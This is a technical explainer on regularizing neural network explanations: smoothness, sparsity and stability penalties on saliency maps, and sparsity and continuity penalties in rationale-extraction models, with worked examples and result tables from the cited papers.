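# Training neural networks for smooth, stable and sparse explanations

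## What a penalty on explanations is and which properties it rewards

A neural network that classifies images, texts or patient records computes each prediction in millions of small arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell from those steps why it made the prediction. Attribution methods partly address this problem by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a score, called an attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. For images, researchers display the scores as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels contributed most.

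People usually compute attributions after training, to inspect a finished model. A group of methods, most of them published between 2016 and 2020, instead adds a term to the training loss that is large when the attributions are ragged, unstable or spread over many features, so the network learns parameters that yield smoother, more stable or sparser explanations. Such a term is a property penalty, which rewards a general property of explanations without specifying which features are correct. With chest X-rays, for example, the penalty might favour maps in which neighbouring pixels have similar scores, without requiring anyone to mark the lesions.

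### Three attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where the size of each weight in w gives the importance of the corresponding pixel of the image I. A linear function approximates a deep network close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S/∂I at the image. The saliency map is the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (for colour images, the largest value over the colour channels). Computing it takes a single backward pass.

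The gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, however, the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. The usual name for this problem is saturation. Integrated gradients, the method that they proposed, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

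IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, and its result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel always scores zero because it equals the baseline.

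*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. It uses the feature maps Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer of an image network, which are small grids that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. It takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to each of the Z cells of a grid and averages these gradients into one weight per feature map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. The saliency map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, so that only regions that raise the class score remain. This map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, two standard image networks of the time. Interpolating it to the size of the image makes it look smooth whatever the network has learned, which matters when comparing the smoothness of maps from different methods.

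### The loss, and the gradient of a gradient

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wrote the training problem in a form that covers any attribution method and any differentiable penalty:

θ* = argmin_θ [ L(θ; X, y) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X)) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and L is the ordinary prediction loss on the inputs X and labels y. Φ(θ, X) is a table of attributions with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. The penalty Ω turns this table into one number, and the weight λ sets how much that number counts. When λ = 0, this is natural training, meaning ordinary training on unmodified examples.

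This loss has the same form as other regularized losses but takes more computation to minimize. Training adjusts θ using the derivative of the total loss with respect to θ, so if the attributions in Φ are derivatives with respect to the input, training has to differentiate a gradient. Take the one-parameter model f(x) = θx². Its input gradient is 2θx, a squared penalty on that gradient is 4θ²x², and the derivative of the penalty with respect to θ is 8θx². In a deep network, the software backpropagates from the output to the input to compute the attributions, then backpropagates through that whole computation to get the derivatives with respect to the parameters.

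*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) traces the technique to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun, who called it "double backpropagation". Ross and Doshi-Velez train the network to minimize H + λ‖∇ₓH‖², where H is the cross-entropy between predictions and labels. This penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, not of a class score, and it rewards gradients for being small everywhere rather than for having any particular pattern.

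Double backpropagation scales poorly to large networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids it with a finite difference. One pass finds the direction of the input gradient. The software treats that direction as a constant and estimates the gradient's size from the change in the loss over a small step along it. This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Using integrated gradients multiplies the computation, because each attribution contains many gradients. Erion and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as standard training. They introduced expected gradients, which average over paths from many training examples,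 partly to reduce this training time.

Penalties on other kinds of attribution do not require the second differentiation. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) introduced networks whose layers compute Shapley values as part of making a prediction. Shapley values come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group. Because the explanation is one of the network's own layers, a penalty on it can be trained with ordinary backpropagation.

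### Annotations, smoothing afterwards and adversarial training

The most common way of training on explanations uses human annotations. A radiologist outlines the lesion, or a reader underlines the words that settle the verdict of a review, and the loss then pulls the model's map towards the marks. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of the field, put this practice and property penalties into one formula:

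L_pred(f(X), Y) + α · L_exp(g(f, X, Y), M̂) + β · Ω(g(f, X, Y))

The function g extracts the explanation from the model f, and M̂ is the annotated "right" explanation. Setting α = 0 removes the annotations and gives the general loss above. Whether somebody has to supply M̂ is therefore a workable test for telling the practices apart, even in borderline cases. For data on gene activity, Erion and colleagues used a penalty that makes the attributions of genes with related functions more similar. This requires a graph of which genes are related, which is outside knowledge, but the graph doesn't specify which genes should matter, so the term is a smoothness penalty and not a form of annotation.

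Gao and colleagues classify property penalties as "property-based regularization", one way to regularize the explanations of individual inputs. They separate it from distillation, in which the explanations of an already trained model guide the new one. Their survey lists five property-based works, compared with many on annotation. Lei and colleagues proposed continuity and sparsity terms for selected words, and Erion and colleagues proposed a smoothness term for images. Halliwell and colleagues made a sparsity penalty depend on whether the model's prediction is correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola regularized gradients to make explanations stable, and Plumb and colleagues combined stability with a term for how well a simple linear model fits the network around each input.

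Another practice leaves training alone and cleans up the map afterwards. SmoothGrad, the best-known example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez worried that such smoothing may hide a sensitivity that the model still has. A large gradient at a background pixel means that a small change to the pixel changes the output, and attackers exploit these gradients to fool networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that explanations need smoothing because something is wrong with the models. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between the two approaches, since a penalty during training changes the learned model and leaves the explanation method fixed.

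Adversarial training has no term for explanations at all, and yet it alters them, which is why studies of saliency maps so often include it. It replaces natural training with the problem

min_θ E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

For each example x, the inner step searches for the alteration δ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than ε. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) approximates the search with 20 or 40 small steps, depending on the dataset. Ross and Doshi-Velez took one step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), and averaged the loss on altered and unaltered examples. Training with this single step acts much like a gradient penalty when the loss is roughly linear within the bound, because the step then raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute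 values of the gradient's entries. Lowering the loss on altered examples therefore also means keeping that sum small. The linear approximation gets worse as ε grows.

### Smoothness, sparsity and stability

Smoothness means that neighbouring or related features receive similar attributions. Its standard measure is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring attributions, so a low value means a smooth map. In an image, the sum covers horizontal and vertical neighbours.

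Sparsity means that a few features carry most of the attribution. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures it. For p attributions, taken as absolute values φ₁ to φₚ,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φᵢ − φⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ φᵢ)

G is 0 when all attributions are equal and 1 − 1/p when one of the p features has all the attribution. The second value is close to 1 for an image with thousands of pixels.

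A row of four features is enough to show how the two measures relate. In the map (0, 1, 1, 0), neighbouring values differ by 1, 0 and 1, so the total variation is 2. For the Gini coefficient, each of the two ones differs by 1 from each of the two zeros. These differences add up to 8 when each pair is counted in both orders, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 gives 0.5.

| Attributions | Total variation | Gini coefficient |
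|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Changing the map (0, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the total variation from 2 to 3 but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because the Gini coefficient ignores position. A uniform map has total variation 0 and Gini coefficient 0, so it is as smooth as possible but also the least sparse. For other maps, smoothness and sparsity need not conflict. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) has the same total attribution and total variation as (0, 1, 1, 0) but is sparser.

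Some penalties also depend on the scale of the attributions. Halving every attribution halves the total variation but doesn't change the Gini coefficient. A network trained with a total-variation penalty on its gradients can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking all of them, without changing their relative sizes. Integrated gradients limit this, because completeness requires them to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

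A sparsity score also depends on whether it is computed before or after averaging over the data. Bhusal and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient of each saliency map, then average over images. Erion and colleagues first average each feature's absolute attributions over the data, then compute the coefficient. Suppose a four-feature model relies on a different single feature for each of four patients. Each individual map has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, but the averaged attributions are uniform and score 0. Per-map sparsity suits a reader who looks at one prediction at a time, but a hospital that wants to collect fewer measurements needs the averaged attributions to be sparse.

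In experiments by Wang and colleagues on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, a penalty on the sum of absolute attributions raised their sparsity score from 0.209 to 0.841. A penalty on the largest attribution alone, meant to stop any single feature from dominating, lowered the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 2.04 to 1.28. Accuracy stayed between 0.957 and 0.960. Wang and colleagues describe the second penalty as smoothing, but it does not depend on which features are neighbours, so it makes attributions more even rather than smoother as defined here. It also raised the sparsity score to 0.429, which shows that evenness and sparsity are not exact opposites in real data.

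A stable explanation changes little when the input changes slightly (input-side stability), or changes in proportion to the change in the model's output (output-side stability). Total variation and the Gini coefficient can't detect instability because they score one map at a time. If the map is (0, 1, 1, 0) for one input and (1, 0, 0, 1) for an almost identical one, both maps have a total variation of 2 and a Gini coefficient of 0.5, even though the value for every feature has flipped. To measure input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues add random noise to an image, keep the cases where the prediction stays the same, and compare the saliency maps before and after with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. For output-side stability, they use relative output stability, which measures the change in the explanation relative to the change in the network's output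 scores; lower values are better. A training penalty can take a simpler form, such as the average squared distance between the map at an input and the maps at points sampled around it.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness means that the explanation reflects what the model actually used to reach its prediction. Smoothness, sparsity and stability do not guarantee faithfulness, even together, because measuring them does not involve comparing the attributions with how the model works. For example, an explainer that returned (1, 1, 1, 1) for every input to every network would produce perfectly smooth and stable maps. One that always returned (2, 0, 0, 0) would be just as stable, and as sparse as four features allow. Both would be wrong about a network that relies only on the fourth feature.

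A penalty during training cannot produce such maps as easily, because the attributions come from the network and the network has to change before they do. But it need not change in the intended way. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2, so a gradient penalty at that point is zero even though the output still depends on x. In principle, a network could satisfy the penalty by becoming flat around its training examples while still using the same features to tell them apart. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question, and it is one reason to test faithfulness separately rather than infer it from a tidy map.

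Most tests of faithfulness alter the input. Comprehensiveness, one of the measures in the survey by Gao and colleagues, is the drop in the predicted probability when the features that the explanation ranks highest are deleted. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. A faithful explanation should give a large drop for comprehensiveness and a small one for sufficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to such tests because an image with pixels removed may resemble nothing in the training data, so the predicted probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the pixels mattered.

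They turned to axioms instead, but the axioms also leave some choices open. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole output, while a Shapley-based method gives each feature half. Both sets of attributions sum to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that each proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Completeness rules out the saturation error but doesn't settle every question about what a model used.

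### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Papers on these penalties often promise trustworthiness, which can mean at least three things. An explanation is trustworthy if it is faithful. A model is trustworthy if its predictions hold up under noise, attack or a change in the data. The word can also refer to whether users trust the system after seeing its explanations.

These meanings are easily confused. Bhusal and colleagues require trustworthy maps to be sparse, stable and faithful, but they also report that 65 participants perceived maps from their method as more trustworthy, which is a finding about people. Gao and colleagues write that more stable explanations "will improve the model's trustworthiness", but this claim about the model needs its own evidence. Their account of faithfulness also includes consistency across similar inputs, which is stability, and, in a medical example, even agreement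 with experts' reasoning. Selvaraju and colleagues were more careful about people's trust. They asked whether explanations help users place *appropriate* trust, and found that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when the two made identical predictions. By that standard, an explanation that made users trust a bad model more would be a failure.

There is evidence from annotation-based training that explanations can improve in one sense without improving in the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that predicted the label during training: a coloured patch in the corner, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Objectives that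 acted on the attribution maps improved agreement with the outline of the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered images, for example with everything except the object masked out, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither kind of improvement reliably brought higher faithfulness. These objectives used information about the correct region, so the result does not carry over directly to property penalties. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a penalty that improves the look of a map has also improved the model, especially when the penalty contains no information about which features are correct.

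## Sparsity and continuity penalties on selected words

A saliency map describes a prediction that the network has already made from the whole input. A text model can instead select a few words, called the rationale, and then predict from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained such a model with two penalties, one on the number of selected words and one on how scattered they are.

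### The generator, the encoder and the loss

The model has two parts. The generator, a recurrent network, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. Drawing from these probabilities yields a mask z, in which zₜ is 1 if the rationale includes word t and 0 if it doesn't. The encoder, a second network, receives only the words with zₜ = 1 and predicts the target y, for example the rating that accompanies a beer review. Training minimizes the average, over the masks that the generator might draw, of

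cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the encoder's prediction, which is small only if the selected words are enough to predict the rating. The ratings are the only supervision. The second term counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which is low when the rationale consists of a few unbroken phrases. If we treat the mask as an attribution whose values can only be 0 or 1, the second term encourages sparsity and the third is the mask's total variation.

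The second term is necessary because, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, nothing else prevents the generator from selecting the whole text, which would turn the model into an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues assumed that a short rationale is easy to interpret, and a later human study of rationale length tested this assumption.

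The generator has two versions. One decides whether to select each word independently of its other selections, given the text. The other goes through the text in order and takes its earlier selections into account, which makes it easier to select whole phrases and avoid selecting the same word twice.

### The penalty on a ten-word sentence

In the sentence "The beer has a deep amber colour and little foam", the continuity penalty counts switches over the nine pairs of neighbouring words. This example uses λ₂ = 2λ₁, as Lei and colleagues did for the beer reviews.

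| Selected words | Number selected | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a deep amber colour" | 4 | 2 | 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 8λ₁ |
| "beer", "deep", "colour", "little" | 4 | 8 | 4λ₁ + 8λ₂ = 20λ₁ |
| the whole sentence | 10 | 0 | 10λ₁ |
| "The" | 1 | 1 | λ₁ + λ₂ = 3λ₁ |

The two four-word selections are equally sparse, but the scattered one has a penalty 12λ₁ higher. For λ₁ = 0.0003, the middle of the three values tried, the difference is 0.0036. Ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this equals the squared error of a prediction that is off by 0.06, or 0.3 stars on the original five-star scale. A scattered rationale is therefore the better choice only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0036.

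The penalty for selecting the whole sentence is only half that for the four scattered words, because the whole sentence contains no switches. Filling a gap between two selected words adds λ₁ to the penalty for each word in the gap, but removing the two switches subtracts 4λ₁. With these weights, filling a gap of up to three words lowers the penalty, even if those words have no bearing on the rating. Some words are therefore in the rationale because of the continuity term, not because the encoder needs them.

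### Why the generator needs a score-function gradient

Backpropagation needs a cost that changes smoothly with the parameters, but a sampled mask contains only zeros and ones. If a training step raises a word's probability of selection from 0.50 to 0.51, most samples give the same mask as before and therefore the same cost. The derivative through the sampled mask is zero wherever it exists, so it gives no direction for updating the generator.

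The expected cost does change smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly requires a sum over all 2ⁿ masks of an n-word text. The beer reviews average 145 words, which gives more than 10⁴³ masks. Lei and colleagues avoided the sum with the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p:

∇ E[cost(z)] = Σ_z cost(z) · ∇p(z|x) = E[ cost(z) · ∇log p(z|x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the generator, so a few draws are enough to estimate it. This method is called the score-function estimator because the gradient of log p is known as the score. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE. The encoder doesn't need this estimator because, once a mask is fixed, the prediction error is differentiable with respect to the encoder's parameters.

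The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose the only decision is whether to select one word, with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is 0.010 with the word and 0.012 without it. The expected loss is 0.010p + 0.012(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −0.002, so training should raise p. A draw that includes the word gives the estimate 0.010/0.5 = 0.020, and a draw that omits it gives −0.012/0.5 = −0.024. These average to −0.002, but each is at least ten times as large in magnitude as the true value, and the first has the wrong sign. With 145 words to decide on at once, training can go a long time without steady progress. In the beer experiment, both versions of the generator selected poor rationales in the early passes through the data and improved only after several more.

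### The beer-review experiment

The data came from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users had written about 1.5 million reviews. Each review has separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and the beer overall. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the rating for smell from praise of the taste. To weaken this shortcut, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four with a linear regression and kept the reviews with the largest errors. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. The researchers dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50%.

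The test set contained 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspects it discusses. Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the target aspect. The generator was compared with two baselines. The first was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that selected the single words and word pairs with the largest weights. The second was an attention model, which gives every word a weight, averages the network's internal states using these weights and predicts from the average. Its rationale is the words with the largest weights. All methods selected about the same share of the text, 13% or 14% for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

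| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, independent selection | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, selection in order | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator's precision was 7 to 16 percentage points higher than attention's, and modelling the selections in order added about one more point. But the annotations record what a sentence is about, not which words justify the rating. In the sentence "the colour is brown", every word counts as correct for appearance, including "the". High precision therefore shows that the generator found the right topic, but not that it selected the words that distinguish a good rating from a bad one.

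A second experiment, which needed no annotated rationales, ranked 20 candidate questions from AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions, by their similarity to a given question. Using the full body of each question gave a mean average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 100) of 53.0, and using only the human-written titles, which summarize the questions well, gave 60.0. The generator that selects words in order reached 54.6 with 11.6% of the words, slightly above the score for the full body but well below the score for the titles.

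### How the weight changes the rationale

Lei and colleagues adjusted λ₁ until the rationales were "neither too long nor too short". The effect of such a weight is clearer in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* by Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), a study of 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model takes the numbered paragraphs that state the facts of a case, selects whole paragraphs as its rationale, and predicts which of 40 articles of the European Convention the applicants claim a state has violated. The sparsity term is λ · |0.3 − s|, where s is the share of paragraphs selected, so the target is 30% and λ sets how strongly training enforces it.

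Chalkidis and colleagues used the paragraphs that the court cites in its reasoning as an approximate answer key. If the court cites k paragraphs, agreement is the percentage of the model's k most confident selections that the court also cites. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs on development data.

| Weight λ | Paragraphs selected (%) | Agreement (%) | Classification F1 (%) |
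|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3 ± 19.3 | 35.1 ± 5.5 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 36.8 ± 8.8 | 72.9 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 31.7 ± 1.1 | 39.0 ± 4.9 | 73.2 ± 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 37.6 ± 7.5 | 30.0 ± 8.4 | 71.3 ± 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 35.7 ± 5.6 | 38.7 ± 7.6 | 71.1 ± 1.7 |

With no sparsity term, the model selected nearly every paragraph. A weight of 0.01 brought the share selected down to the target and barely affected classification performance. Agreement peaked at a weight of 0.1 and fell to 30.0 at 0.5, about the level that randomly chosen paragraphs reached on the test set (30.7), but rose again to 38.7 at 1.0. The standard deviations range from 5 to 9 points, so the data do not establish a smooth peak. They show more clearly that the length of a rationale is easy to control but its content is not. The share selected was about the same at weights of 0.01 and 0.1, while individual runs differed widely in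 which paragraphs they chose.

In this setting, the continuity term lowered agreement from 39.0 to 34.1 at a weight of 0.01 and to 23.9 at 0.1, while the average share selected rose to 49.4%. The share rose as the ten-word example would suggest, since selecting everything is one way to have no switches. Chalkidis and colleagues had predicted that the term would not help, because each paragraph of facts is self-contained and relevant paragraphs need not be adjacent. Words are different because a phrase loses its meaning when it is broken up.

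### Targets and budgets instead of weights

The weight on a sparsity penalty controls the length of the rationale only indirectly, so finding a weight that gives the desired length takes repeated training runs. Bastings and colleagues instead let the user specify the share of text to select and adjust the weight during training. They minimize the prediction loss plus λ(R − r), where R is the expected share of selected text and r is the target. The weight λ rises while R is above the target and falls while R is below it. This method is called Lagrangian relaxation.

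Their method also does without the score-function estimate. In place of a coin flip for each word, it draws z from a distribution that they call HardKuma, in the following steps:

1. Draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), where the generator supplies a and b for each word.
3. Stretch the result to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1 with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Set z to t, but replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

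For a = b = 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1. The rest lie in between, where a small change in a or b changes z slightly, so backpropagation has a usable gradient. The probability that z is exactly 0 is 1 − (1 − (1/12)^a)^b. If the words are selected independently, the expected numbers of selected words and switches can be calculated from this probability without sampling.

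On the beer reviews, HardKuma selected exactly the specified shares of words and reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation of the original method scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%. When they combined the automatic weight with coin-flip masks, training became unstable, and in some runs the generator selected every word. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews with five sentiment classes, HardKuma reached 45.8% test accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for coin-flip masks and 47.4% for the full text.

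Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derived a target from information theory. A good rationale, on this account, retains as little information as possible about the text and as much as possible about the label. In their loss this becomes

E[ −log q(y | m ⊙ x) ] + β Σⱼ KL( p(mⱼ|x) ‖ Bernoulli(π) )

Here m ⊙ x is the text with the unselected sentences masked out, q is the probability that the encoder gives to the correct label, and π is the desired share of selected sentences, for example 0.2. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For π = 0.2, it is 0 for a sentence with a 20% chance of selection, 1.61 for one that is certain to be selected and 0.22 for one that is certain to be omitted. The divergence therefore penalizes departures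 from π in both directions, whereas a term that counts selections adds no penalty for an omitted sentence and so keeps favoring shorter rationales.

Paranjape and colleagues compared the divergence with a counting penalty that applied only above the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the target was 20%. Models trained with the counting penalty selected 4% of the text on average, and those trained with the divergence selected 22%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a text, the shares were 17% with the counting penalty and 21% with the divergence, for the same target. The divergence also gave better predictions on all six datasets, though often by a small margin. On FEVER it scored 84.7, compared with 83.3 for the counting penalty and 89.5 for a model that used the full text.

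When the trained model is in use, Paranjape and colleagues' method keeps the highest-ranked π% of sentences in every text. Giving all rationales the same relative length makes comparisons between methods fair, but texts differ in how much evidence they contain. A review whose verdict takes one sentence gets the same percentage as a review that weighs several points. Paranjape and colleagues found that accuracy and agreement with human rationales tended to rise together, and suggested that such models "likely engender more trust", but they did not measure trust. Some errors show that the model can treat matching words as evidence. Given the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking" and a text that names *forced* labour as a reason, the model answered that the text supported the claim.

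### When the rationale is a code for the label

All these methods assume that if the encoder can predict the label from a few words, those words are evidence for it. This can fail because the generator processes the whole text, so it may infer the label and pass it on through its choice of words. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, gave a minimal example with two classes, in which the generator selects the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The encoder can then predict the label perfectly from the selected word's position, whatever the word is.

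Neither penalty prevents the generator from using its selection as a code. In the ten-word example, selecting a single word at the start or end gives a penalty of 3λ₁, which is lower than for any other non-empty selection. This selection is as sparse as a rationale can be and has no gaps. The encoder uses only the selected word, so in a narrow sense the explanation is faithful to the encoder. It is not faithful to the whole model, because the generator relied on other words to choose that one.

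To see whether such codes occur in practice, Yu and colleagues trained the original method on short passages about a beer's appearance, penalizing rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The generator tended to select colour words. For a positive passage that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". They suspected that it was using some colour words to signal positive labels and others to signal negative ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text, which suggested to them that the code had not carried over to new reviews. This evidence is indirect, since drinkers may actually prefer some colours. It still exposes a weakness in the earlier beer experiment, which counts a colour word in a sentence about appearance as correct even if the word is only part of a code.

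The clearest case came from a change Yu and colleagues made to improve accuracy. They had a classifier predict the label from the full text and gave this prediction to the generator as an additional input. They then trained a separate network to predict the label from the words the generator had *not* selected. The rationales averaged eight words.

| Short appearance reviews | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from unselected words (%) |
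|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original method | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Generator given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |

When the generator received the predicted label as an input, its eight selected words predicted the label as well as the full text, which gave 87.1% accuracy. But the unselected words still gave 85.8%, more than the text left after deleting random words. The generator had left nearly all the evidence outside the rationale, so the eight words must have carried the label in some other way. With the original method, accuracy from the unselected words fell to 74.6%, so selection did remove evidence and, at least on these data, the rationales were not mere codes. Yu and colleagues also expected codes to be less common when the model predicts a numerical rating, as in the first beer experiment, because a number gives the generator more detailed feedback than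 a yes-or-no label.

### Penalizing evidence left outside the rationale

The remedy that Yu and colleagues proposed makes this check part of training. A third network, the complement predictor, learns to predict the label from the unselected words, and the generator's loss gains the term

λ_g · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the encoder's loss on the selected words, L_c is the complement predictor's loss on the rest, and h is a margin. The term is zero when the unselected words predict the label worse than the selected ones by at least h. A generator that selects the first or last word as a code for the label leaves almost all the evidence to the complement predictor, so its penalty is about h.

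Adding the complement predictor's term to the generator with the predicted label lowered accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy on the selected words fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. On full beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, the same generator's precision rose from 68.4% to 85.7%. The effect on the original method was smaller. Accuracy on the unselected words fell from 74.6% to 73.2%, although at a selection rate of 20% the rationales recovered 85.2% of the annotated text instead of 80.0%. The complement predictor thus helps most when the generator can easily encode the label.

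Yu and colleagues proved that a selection rule minimizes their loss if the selected words are sufficient for the prediction, the remaining words contain too little evidence for it, and the selection stays within the limits on length and number of pieces. The proof does not guarantee that such a rule exists for a given dataset or that training will find it. A short rationale can't contain all the evidence when a text repeats it, which may be why the remedy helped less on AskUbuntu. With 20% of the words selected, the mean average precision there was 48.6 from the rationale and 46.1 from the remaining words.

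Results on the court cases were weaker. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the unselected paragraphs predicted the alleged violations about as well with the same penalty (an F1 of 59.0) as with the sparsity term alone (58.8). They attributed this to the margin h, which is hard to choose when a case can involve several articles and some are much easier to predict than others. Their alternative requires the selected paragraphs to beat a random selection of the target length, and compares predicted probabilities instead of losses. It lowered the F1 from unselected paragraphs to 55.9. In 50 cases annotated by a legal expert, agreement with the expert was 53.6%, against 35.1% for random paragraphs and 51.9% with the sparsity term alone. Given the variation between runs, the improvement over the sparsity term alone is too small to count as a clear difference.

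Unselected text can also affect their model's prediction in a second way. Before the model applies the mask, two network layers combine information across all the paragraphs, so the representation of a selected paragraph may contain information from unselected ones. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happens. The encoder has to process the selected text from scratch to guarantee that the prediction depends only on that text.

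### Training the selector and the classifier separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) replaces joint training with a method called FRESH. FRESH trains an ordinary classifier on the full texts and uses it only to score words, by their gradients or attention weights. A fixed rule then selects either the k highest-scoring words or the span of k consecutive words with the highest total score as the rationale. Finally, FRESH trains a new classifier on the rationales alone. It needs no sparsity or continuity penalties because k fixes the rationale's length and selecting a span guarantees continuity.

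Their stated aim was easier training, but the separation also means that training no longer encourages a code, since the selector is not rewarded when the final classifier succeeds. They compared FRESH with the two jointly trained methods, after rebuilding all three on the language model BERT and its variants. The scores below are macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores), and each is the better of the results for scattered words and unbroken spans.

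| Dataset and share of text kept | Full text | Joint training, coin-flip masks | Joint training, HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AGNews (news topics), 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials), 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movies (film reviews), 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension), 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

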